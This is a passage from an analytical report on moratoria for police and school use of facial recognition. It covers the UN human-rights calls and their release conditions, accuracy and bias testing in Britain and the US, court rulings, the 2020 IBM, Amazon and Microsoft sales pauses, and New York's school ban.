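A plan that passes all of these tests must still leave the essence of the right intact, so a state could not justify permanent identification in every public place by defending each camera separately.

Accuracy has no heading of its own because it matters to several of them. If 100,000 people pass through the station each day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, it will flag about 100 innocent people daily. These false matches make the tool worse at finding fugitives, which weakens the case for necessity, and harm more people, which weakens the case for proportionality. If most of the 100 belong to one ethnic group, the tool probably fails on discrimination as well. More accurate software would help with all three, but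 not with legality.

The same test explains why Bachelet asked for both a ban and moratoria. OHCHR noted that some measures fail it whatever the details, such as forcing telecommunications companies to keep records of everyone's communications. A ban suits these measures, while a moratorium suits technologies that might pass with laws and evidence that do not yet exist. Bachelet's stated reason for the moratoria was that assessing and addressing the risks can take time.

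Article 17 already prohibits unjustified surveillance, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) states that governments restricting a Covenant right "must demonstrate their necessity". In practice, the police usually start using a system and defend it later, if someone challenges them. A moratorium would require them to justify the system before they start using it.

The 2021 report sets two different standards for lifting a moratorium. In paragraph 45, Bachelet wanted states to halt potentially high-risk technology until it was certain that its use "cannot violate human rights". Paragraph 59 requires only adequate safeguards and, for biometrics, the absence of *significant* accuracy issues. A system that officers occasionally misused could satisfy paragraph 59 if an overseer was likely to catch them, but it would fail paragraph 45 because misuse would still be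 possible. No police power could meet paragraph 45's standard if it were read literally, since officers with valid warrants sometimes search the wrong house and no court can rule this out in advance.

"Cannot violate" need not mean "cannot intrude", because a lawful, necessary and proportionate interference does not violate the Covenant. Even on this milder reading, the condition would require a guarantee about how people will behave, which neither a statute nor a laboratory test can give. Kaye's report has a similar discrepancy. Its introduction refers to safeguards that would "guarantee" legitimate use, but a later passage refers to measures to "prevent or mitigate" abuse. Paragraph 45 of Bachelet's report could be quoted in support of a permanent halt and paragraph 59 in support of a short one, but paragraph 59 is the better guide to what she was asking governments to do because it contains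 the formal recommendations.

### Who receives the demonstration?

To end the biometric moratorium, "the authorities responsible", presumably the police forces and ministries that want to use the technology, must "demonstrate compliance". OHCHR did not say to whom they must demonstrate it or who may find the demonstration inadequate. The moratorium on high-risk AI requires only that safeguards be "in place", without requiring anyone to demonstrate that they are.

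There are reasonable grounds for not naming who should judge whether the conditions have been met. Human-rights treaties place duties on states, and the Human Rights Committee accepts that each state will carry them out through its own constitutional structure. The natural judge may be a constitutional court in one country and a parliamentary committee or a privacy commissioner in another, so a single choice by OHCHR would suit many countries badly. OHCHR also could not appoint itself without powers that governments have never given it.

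Many countries also have suitable bodies already. Bachelet listed data-protection authorities, consumer agencies, sector regulators, anti-discrimination bodies and national human-rights institutions as parts of an oversight system, alongside courts and parliaments. For human-rights lawyers, the settled meaning of "demonstrate" is that the state bears the burden of proof before whichever body hears the challenge, so the drafters may have thought it unnecessary to name a body.

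A case from Mauritius shows that this can work. Under a 2013 law, the country put citizens' fingerprints on the chips of their identity cards. Maharajah Madhewoo, a Mauritian, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that this violated his privacy. The Committee agreed and found insufficient guarantees that the data would be secure, according to its *Mauritius* (2021). Mauritius lost because it had given too little information about its protective measures, according to Biometric Update's *UN finds storing biometric data on Mauritius ID cards violates privacy*. The Committee did not need proof that anyone had stolen a fingerprint.

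The same case shows the limits of relying on existing bodies. Madhewoo had already lost before the Privy Council in London, Mauritius's final court of appeal, according to Le Matinal's *UNHRC*. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021) records that two of its members dissented. When several bodies can judge the same safeguards, a government can rely on whichever one approves. The Committee's decision came about eight years after the law. The Committee can hear individual complaints only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, which the United States, Britain and China have not, and it cannot enforce its findings.

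Another disadvantage of having courts judge whether a release condition has been met is that they must wait for someone to sue. People usually don't know when a camera has scanned their face in the street. Kaye found that people rarely win domestic cases over unlawful surveillance, partly because targets seldom learn of it and partly because judges defer to claims of national security. In 2020 OHCHR reported that police in several countries used facial recognition at protests with weak oversight or none, and in 2021 it described an "immense accountability gap" in the handling of data worldwide. If existing institutions are failing to control these systems, it is hard to trust them to decide when a halt should end.

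The omission also means that if a country has no independent body with power over the police, the government that wants the cameras writes the safeguards, declares them adequate and lifts the halt. The American pauses on biological research had a similar arrangement, but the funding agencies had to persuade a sceptical scientific community, while an interior ministry with a secret watchlist faces no comparable group.

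All three reports ask for a halt "until" something happens, so a moratorium on these terms would continue by default if nobody reached a decision. But it would begin only where a government adopted it. Elsewhere, use continued by default, and the conditions for lifting a moratorium never applied. Tim Engelhardt, an OHCHR human-rights officer, said at the 2021 launch that he did not foresee a solution within the coming year, according to Global Issues' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021). OHCHR repeated the call in 2022 and added hacking tools, as Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools* reports.

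Without creating a new institution, OHCHR could have specified who decides whether the conditions have been met. The second of its five recommendations already requires every state to have an independent overseer. OHCHR could have added that police may not resume using the technology until that overseer publicly certifies that the other conditions have been met. It could also have used the reports that governments regularly submit to the Human Rights Committee. Since 1988, the Committee has asked that these reports identify the authorities that may approve interference with privacy and those that control it. A government that wanted to lift its moratorium could have included its evidence in its report, where other governments and its own citizens could read it.

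## Accuracy tests and police trials, 2018 to 2026

Laboratories can now measure fairly precisely how often facial recognition software errs and whether its errors fall more on some groups than on others, which is the technical half of Bachelet's condition for lifting the moratorium. But the results depend heavily on how the police set up the software, so the same product can pass on one setting and fail on another.

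### How a face search goes wrong

When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the software makes a one-to-one comparison with a stored face. Police mostly use one-to-many searches, which compare one face with every face in a collection. In live facial recognition, the software compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In a retrospective search, an officer uses a still image, perhaps from a shop's security camera, to search a database such as custody photographs.

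The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. A live system raises an alert when the best score passes a threshold set by the police. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. The false-alert rate matters more to passers-by, because it is the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert. The system compares each passer-by with the whole list, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people who are on the list.

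### Early evidence of bias

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The study showed that a good average can hide a very bad result for one group. It could not show how often police software would pick out the wrong person, because identifying someone is a different task from guessing their sex. Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, blames part of the problem on training data, because until recently nearly all the large collections of face images contained too many white men.

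In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial identification algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. They were highest for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which again suggests that training data matter. In one-to-many searches, false matches were more common for African American women, but some of the most accurate algorithms had no measurable gap. Bias therefore depended on the product, and a buyer could avoid the worst of it.

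Overall accuracy was also improving quickly. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithms failed in 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, compared with 4% in 2014. NIST still tests new algorithms, and the best ones find the right person in more than 99% of searches with good photographs, though many products still make far more false matches for some groups than for others.

### Two error rates from one trial

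Street cameras film people in motion, in bad light and half hidden behind others. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of the ten trials of live facial recognition that London's Metropolitan Police held between 2016 and 2019. They analysed 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The software had correctly identified eight of those stopped, so the reviewers could confirm only 19% of the 42 matches as correct.

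The Met replied that its error rate was about one in a thousand. Both figures could be right, because the reviewers divided the errors by the number of matches and the Met divided them by the number of people who walked past. Fussey and Murray also found that some watchlists were out of date and included people whose cases the courts had already dealt with. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

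### Testing the police systems

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later tested the software that the Met and South Wales Police were using. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) reports that about 400 actors and police cadets walked repeatedly past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The testers then replayed the footage against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, far longer than any the police used, to produce enough errors to count.

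At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the list. With a more realistic list of 10,000 faces, it would falsely flag about one passer-by in 6,000. The earlier software recognised about 72% and, with a shorter list, falsely flagged one in 1,000.

Mansfield judged the system equitable at 0.60 because the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. But only seven volunteers, none of them white, set off false alerts at that setting, which is too few to show that all groups fare equally. At a looser threshold of 0.56, the number rose to 33, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, although white volunteers had made nearly half of the walks. That difference was statistically significant. A stricter threshold makes such errors rare but leaves the bias in the software's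 scores.

In Bachelet's condition, "significant" could have a statistician's meaning, unlikely to have arisen by chance, or a lawyer's, important to the people affected. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which reused the 2022 footage to test a rival product, combines the two. Under its criteria, a system fails if a statistically significant gap leaves some group with a false-alert rate above one in 1,000, a limit taken from police guidance. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the system failed because the rate for Black women was about one in 375. With 1,800 faces, it passed at the same threshold because every group's rate was ten times lower.

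Errors also fall unevenly on individuals. At a threshold of 55, three volunteers set off all seven false alerts, and the published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist may be flagged repeatedly.

### A worked example

The National Physical Laboratory's figures allow an estimate of the results a police force would get. On the busiest day of filming, about 38,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street. Suppose the police scan 380,000 people over ten such days, 100 of whom are on a watchlist of 18,000, with the threshold set at 55. The laboratory expects the system to produce one false alert for every 5,700 people who are not on the list and to recognize 89.3% of those who are.

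- **False alerts:** 379,900 ÷ 5,700 = about 67.
- **True alerts:** 100 × 0.893 = about 89.
- **Share of alerts that are wrong:** 67 ÷ (67 + 89) = 43%.

A system that wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of innocent passers-by is therefore wrong in more than two out of five alerts, because innocent people outnumber wanted ones by almost 3,800 to one. The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

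| Threshold | False alerts | True alerts | Wanted people missed | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 458 | 94 | 6 | 83% |
| 50 | 200 | 92 | 8 | 68% |
| 55 | 67 | 89 | 11 | 43% |
| 60 | 19 | 87 | 13 | 18% |

Raising the alert threshold from 50 to 60 prevents false alerts for 181 people but misses five more wanted people. The change seems worthwhile unless one of those five is about to hurt somebody.

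The share of alerts that are wrong depends as much on the number of wanted people in the crowd as on the threshold. If only ten of the 380,000 were on the list, the same software at a threshold of 55 would still produce about 67 false alerts but only nine true ones, so 88% of alerts would be wrong. A regulator therefore cannot certify a product as accurate once and for all. A usable release condition would have to set the threshold, the length of the watchlist, and the acceptable share of wrong alerts in the places where police plan to use the software.

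### Results in the street

The Met's recent figures are much better than those in the example. The force scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported a false-alert rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. A stricter threshold probably explains much of the improvement, since Mansfield recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64. South East Londoner reports that the share of alerts that were wrong, the measure on which the 2019 trials looked bad, fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the cameras with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

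Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged that year were Black. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the share of people passing the cameras who were Black. If half were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in eighteen. If the share matched London's population, about one in seven, this would almost never happen. The watchlist could also explain part of the imbalance, because a list with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more potential lookalikes.

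Police cannot tell from their records how many wanted people the cameras miss, because nobody knows who those people were. Researchers from the University of Cambridge measured the miss rate for Essex Police by sending nearly 200 volunteers past the force's cameras. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, far below the 89% that laboratory tests suggest.

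The system was also significantly more likely to recognise Black volunteers than others. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, told Computer Weekly that a Black offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified than an offender of another ethnicity. A test that counts only false alerts would not detect this disparity, because nobody is misidentified. But the effect is still discriminatory if the police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders who committed the same crimes.

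In March 2026 the data-protection regulator disclosed that Essex Police had paused its cameras because of the study, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) reports that by 20 March the force had updated the software and revised its policies, and was preparing to restart. The pause was a small conditional moratorium in which the force both imposed the halt and decided when the problem was fixed.

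An accurate system can still be of little use. Railway police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The accuracy was excellent, but it would be hard to show that the scanning was necessary. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, did much better, with the Metropolitan Police making 173 arrests after about 470,000 people had passed, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

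### Database searches and wrongful arrests

The best-documented wrongful arrests come from retrospective searches, mostly in the United States. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after software matched a poor image from a shop's camera to his driving-licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests nationwide, and most people in the known cases are Black. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone.

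Many retrospective systems have no threshold and list the closest faces, so when the right person is not in the database, they still return candidates, all of them wrong. In Mansfield's tests, such searches put the correct face first every time the person was in the database. Even a wrong top candidate may look very like the culprit, so a witness who picks that face from a line-up adds little independent evidence.

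Searches from an officer's phone worked the same way when the laboratory tested them. Privacy International (2026) reports that the Met began a six-month trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' phones in November 2026.

The largest demographic gaps in the British tests were in the software that searches the Police National Database. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects at the same threshold. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. Police were already using this software across the country. The data-protection regulator complained that nobody had told it about the problem, and the police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said it was "more by luck than design" that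 no case of harm had come to light, according to DIGIT. The government responded in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that training and working practices protected the public. It ordered an inspection but did not halt use of the software.

### What the courts decided

English courts have twice considered whether the legal safeguards for live facial recognition are adequate. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after its cameras had probably scanned him while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, finding that the force's policy left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data-protection assessment was deficient and that the force had not properly checked, as equality law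 required, whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges held that the police had a legal duty to test the software for bias, but they did not find that it was biased. Bridges lost on proportionality because the court accepted that the benefits of the two deployments had justified the intrusion on his privacy. A year later the Met obtained government money for the study that Mansfield carried out.

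The second case concerned the policy the Met adopted in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, had been passing London Bridge when the system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch.

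They lost in April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the Met's policy now limits the cameras to crime hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires officers to assess proportionality before each deployment. The judges concluded that these rules supplied what South Wales Police had lacked in 2020.

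The Met's victory settled only whether its policy gave officers too much discretion. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty, so the court did not rule on either point. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, criticises the questions that this framing left open. The safeguards that the court approved are the Met's own policy, which the force can rewrite without asking Parliament. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

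### Had the pause done its work?

Britain never adopted a national moratorium, but the police had to answer the objections behind the calls for one, and they can fairly argue that they have. The software makes far fewer mistakes than it did in 2019, an outside laboratory has identified settings at which accuracy does not differ significantly between ethnic groups, and a court has approved the rules. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023) welcomed the laboratory's study as an answer to calls for independent testing. On this view, the demand for a pause worked even though most forces never formally paused, and anyone who still objects is now making a different argument.

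Many opponents, like Khoo in Canada, had never relied on accuracy alone. Big Brother Watch (2023) responded to the same study by calling live facial recognition "suspicionless mass surveillance". Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, propose weighing the harm a wanted person might do against the loss of privacy, which grows with the number of people scanned, however accurate the software is. A further objection concerns watchlists, because correctly recognising someone does not establish that the police had a good reason to look for them. Most of the people the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*.

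The police have the better case on false alerts from live cameras at strict thresholds. But the findings on Essex and the national database came years after the software had supposedly improved, so the technical condition needs checking with every new product and setting. The opponents are right that accuracy alone was the wrong condition to rely on. Bachelet's condition had both a technical and a legal half, but the technical half advanced much faster because companies could improve the software without government help, while only Parliament could pass a law. In June 2026 Big Brother Watch was still asking the Met to stop until Parliament legislated. By October the force was planning permanent cameras on Oxford Street for December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

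## Company moratoria on selling facial recognition to police, 2020

Companies can also stop selling facial recognition while legislators write rules for it. In June 2020, two weeks after the killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced they would not supply the technology to American police. Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for Congress to regulate it. Congress has still not passed such a law more than six years later.

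### Three announcements in four days

IBM acted first. On 8 June 2020, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). He opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. In the full letter, reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, he also called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition. Krishna set no conditions for IBM's return to the market, so this was an exit rather than a moratorium.

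Amazon followed on Wednesday with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is its cloud service for analysing images. Amazon hoped that the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but the pause would then end whether or not Congress had acted.

In 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new regulations* (2020). Microsoft was the only one of the three companies to set a real condition for lifting its moratorium.

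| Term | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "General purpose" products, for every customer | Police use of its facial recognition | Sales to US police departments |
| Release condition | None | One year passes | A national law grounded in human rights |
| Judge of the condition | Not applicable | None needed | Not named, so presumably Microsoft |
| Default | The exit continues | The halt lapses in June 2021 | The halt continues |
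| Enforcement | IBM's own word | Amazon's own word | Microsoft's own word |

### What the companies left out

The three companies did not mention federal agencies such as the FBI. The Associated Press asked Amazon whether its pause covered them and got no answer, according to Courthouse News. Smith's phrase "police departments" also left it unclear whether Microsoft's pause covered federal agencies. A week later, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

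Microsoft's promise did not cover police in other countries, and Amazon did not say whether its promise did. Krishna did not explain in his letter what would happen to customers who already had IBM's software. An IBM spokesperson said the company would stop selling, developing and updating the products, according to Consumer Reports' *IBM Exits Facial Recognition Business, Citing Concerns Over Racial Bias*.

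Amazon also kept supplying organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims. One of them, Marinus Analytics, sells investigative tools to law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, listed four outside facial recognition services that federal investigators had used. Two came from Marinus and Thorn, both of which Amazon had exempted by name. Police could therefore still benefit from Amazon's software by buying a partner's product.

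### What became of the pauses

In May 2021, a few weeks before its one-year pause was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice", according to the Reuters report *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon gave neither an end date nor a reason, as WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* noted. The extension removed the expiry date without setting a condition for lifting the pause, so the pause now continues unless Amazon decides otherwise.

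Amazon's moratorium still stands, but its wording is narrower than in 2020. The service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, dated 11 May 2026, apply it to "police departments" that use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and exempt searches for missing persons. Volunteers in Israel ran such searches in October 2023, comparing images of the Hamas attack with photographs from the Israeli government and families. They identified about 60 missing people, according to Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead*.

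A separate clause sets rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. Sustained surveillance of one person requires independent review, such as a court order, except in emergencies. These rules are odd because the moratorium forbids what they regulate. AWS may be keeping them for when the moratorium ends, or it may think that some agencies, such as the FBI, are not police departments and so can use the feature now.

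In January 2024, reporters noticed a new FBI entry, Project Tyr, in the Justice Department's public list of its AI projects. The FBI was starting to customise Amazon's Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI could also match faces. Amazon denied having relaxed the moratorium and said that many of Rekognition's features don't involve comparing faces. It described the moratorium as applying to "police departments", which again left unclear whether it covered the FBI.

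The entry does not prove that Amazon broke its promise. But an outsider could not easily discover a breach, because Amazon writes and interprets the promise, and only Amazon can check whether customers keep to it. FedScoop (2026) reports that the FBI had 50 AI projects in 2025, including facial recognition, up from 19 in 2024.

In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition services and gave existing customers a year to get approval, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In May 2024 it barred customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's language models, from using the service for facial recognition "by or for" US police departments, Quartz reported. The words "or for" extend the ban to contractors working on a department's behalf, whom Amazon's wording does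 not clearly cover.

For police outside the United States, the 2024 rules prohibit only real-time recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras and dashcams, and not searches of stored photographs. Microsoft had already refused a Californian police department that wanted real-time recognition on such cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. In the United States, Microsoft's original condition remains unmet, and the company has not announced that it will resume sales without it.

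IBM's exit has been the easiest to reinterpret. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £54.7 million to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office. The plans included matching fingerprints and, later, faces for immigration officials and the police. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was not general-purpose and could not take in video, which mass surveillance would normally require. The defence is literally correct, since IBM was building the system for one customer, but readers of the 2020 headlines would hardly have expected IBM to be helping police match faces three years later.

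### Who supplied the police

The companies that supplied facial recognition to most American police forces never paused sales. The search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit ran on a system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company that packages other firms' algorithms. Its components came from NEC, a Japanese electronics company, and Rank One Computing of Colorado. Detroit's council voted to extend the city's DataWorks contract in September 2020, three months after the pauses, when the Williams case was already public. The FBI's national face database used matching software from the American arm of Idemia, a French company.

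Clearview AI, the face-search company, had recently decided to work only with government bodies, according to Consumer Reports. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, responded to the June announcements by saying that the company would stay in the market that others were leaving. By March 2023 he claimed that US police had run nearly a million searches. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview. A government inventory published in January 2026 lists NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, an app that federal immigration agents use to scan people's faces in the street.

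These contracts do not show that police replaced Amazon's software with Clearview's or NEC's. Amazon never disclosed how many forces used Rekognition, and reporters knew of at least two, in Florida and Oregon, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). The Florida force, in Orlando, had already abandoned its trial in 2019. The only well-documented local force that lost a working tool was therefore the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition to compare surveillance images with old custody photographs. There may have been others, since Consumer Reports wrote that state and local police departments and ICE were using the software, but the pauses mostly left the market unchanged.

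### Waiting for Congress

A voluntary pause puts pressure on a legislature only if someone with influence misses the product. Police could easily continue face searches without the companies that had paused sales, unlike the recombinant-DNA work of 1974, which depended on the scientists who paused it. Police departments therefore had no reason to ask Congress for a law, and members of Congress lost nothing by not passing one.

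Smith warned at the time that if every responsible company were to "cede this market" to less scrupulous ones, the people the pauses were meant to protect would be no better off, according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police*. He concluded that Congress had to act. Microsoft had been asking for federal rules since 2018, and The Next Web's *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) suggested that its refusal to sell might help bring them about.

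Microsoft could try to influence the law it was waiting for. In March 2020 Washington, its home state, had adopted a statute that restricts police use of facial recognition without prohibiting it. According to Consumer Reports, Microsoft lobbied for the statute and celebrated its passage, while many privacy experts thought it was too weak. A federal law modeled on it could have let Microsoft start selling to police under rules it had helped to shape. Smith also named nobody else to decide whether a law was "grounded in human rights", so Microsoft could have accepted a weak law or rejected a strong one.

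Amazon had a similar interest. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2019 that he wanted regulation but that "you don't want to put the brakes on" a technology with good uses. A seller has reason to prefer a law that permits sales, so its view of which safeguards are adequate deserves some suspicion. Companies can still properly ask for rules, and Microsoft and Amazon know more about the software than most legislators do.

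In 2020, the bill most likely to regulate police use of facial recognition was the Justice in Policing Act, a wide-ranging police reform bill. It would have required police to get a warrant before running facial recognition on body-camera footage. IBM supported the bill, and Christopher Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, later urged Congress to pass it. The House passed the bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but it died in the Senate, mainly over other parts of police reform, such as officers' immunity from lawsuits. Even if it had become law, a rule limited to body cameras might not have satisfied Smith's condition.

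Congress has not enacted a federal moratorium either, although lawmakers proposed one again in September 2026 (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Microsoft's condition therefore depends on a legislature that has repeatedly considered the subject without settling it. That condition would suit a company that wanted to stay out of the police market permanently, but Microsoft's lobbying suggests that it did want a law.

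### Did the pauses matter?

Some campaigners called Amazon's announcement a "public relations stunt", according to Thorbecke (2020), in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*. The pauses cost the companies little money. Microsoft had no police departments as customers for its facial recognition when Smith spoke, IBM's business trailed its competitors', and Amazon gave up few known contracts. All three continued to sell other technology to governments.

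IBM's promise cost it little, but it may still have influenced other companies. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies facial recognition, told Consumer Reports that whatever IBM was sacrificing, its exit increased "the pressure on others to do better right away". Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements within the next three days, which fits his prediction. But the ACLU had already been campaigning against Amazon's police sales for two years (ACLU, 2020), and employees at both companies were objecting to police contracts, so IBM's announcement probably affected the timing of the companies' decisions more than the decisions themselves.

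There is no good evidence that any city banned facial recognition because of the company pauses. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had all banned government use of it in 2019, so the companies were partly following the cities. Boston adopted a ban two weeks after the pauses, but its councillors had proposed it earlier, and the protests over Floyd's death would explain both the pauses and the ban's adoption. Amazon lobbied the city council of Portland, Oregon, while it was preparing a ban that also covered private businesses. The pauses may still have helped campaigners by making it harder to call their concerns extreme.

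The companies changed what large technology firms considered acceptable to sell, at least for a while. Amazon has kept its moratorium for more than six years, long after most of the publicity faded, which suggests it was not just a publicity stunt. But the specialist firms that dominate the police market never adopted the same norm. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, decided in 2019 not to put face matching on them after its ethics board advised against it, but in December 2025 it began testing the feature with police in Edmonton, Canada.

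Even campaigners who welcomed Amazon's extension did not want to rely on it. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, told The Daily Dot that Amazon "could change its mind tomorrow". The ACLU (2021) asked the federal government and state legislatures to end police use of facial recognition, whichever company sold it.

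## Facial recognition moratoria that became law, 2019 to 2026

While Microsoft waited for Congress, California, New York, Vermont, Virginia and Italy each enacted a moratorium on facial recognition between 2019 and 2021. California's expired and was not replaced. Virginia's lasted a year, until the legislature allowed police to use the technology. Those in New York, Vermont and Italy remain at least partly in force, though New York's now works much like a ban.

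### New York's schools

In January 2020 the school district in Lockport, a small city near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system bought with state money. Parents and civil-liberties groups objected, and by the end of the year a state measure had halted the technology in every school in New York. Lawmakers soon rewrote the measure and moved it into the state's technology law, and the governor signed that version on 28 January 2021, according to the legislative history in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A954* (2021).

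*N.Y. State Technology Law Section 106-B* prohibits public and private schools from buying or using biometric identification, apart from some checks on staff. The prohibition runs until 1 July 2022 or until the commissioner of education authorises the technology, "whichever occurs later", so it continues past that date unless the commissioner gives authorisation.

The commissioner could not authorise the technology until the state's Office of Information Technology Services had held public hearings and published a report. The report had to cover twelve topics, including false identifications in different groups of people, the cost of the equipment, and whether the technology made anyone safer. The legislature did not specify what the report had to find, but it named who would study the question and who would decide it, and gave neither role to a school that wanted the cameras. The UN's calls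 for moratoria never named anyone for either role.

The office published its report on 7 August 2023, thirteen months after the earliest date the halt could have ended. Seven weeks later the commissioner, Betty Rosa, barred schools from buying or using facial recognition unless she issued a new order. In the order, the New York State Education Department (2023) cited studies that found potentially higher rates of false matches for people of colour, women, children and others. It also noted that there was little information about real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence. Schools that had bought systems with state bond money had to certify that they no longer used them.

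Rosa let each school decide whether to use other biometric tools, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and the views of parents. She found the concerns about fingerprinting minimal, but described those about iris scans, voice recognition and DNA sequencing as unknown, because New York schools hardly used them. A lack of evidence therefore counted against facial recognition but in favour of the other tools. A legislature that wants to keep a technology off until someone has tested it would have to write that into the release condition.

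The same order produced opposite headlines, each accurate about part of it. The Associated Press report *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (Newsday, 2023) announced a ban, while the Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, celebrated the end of one in *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

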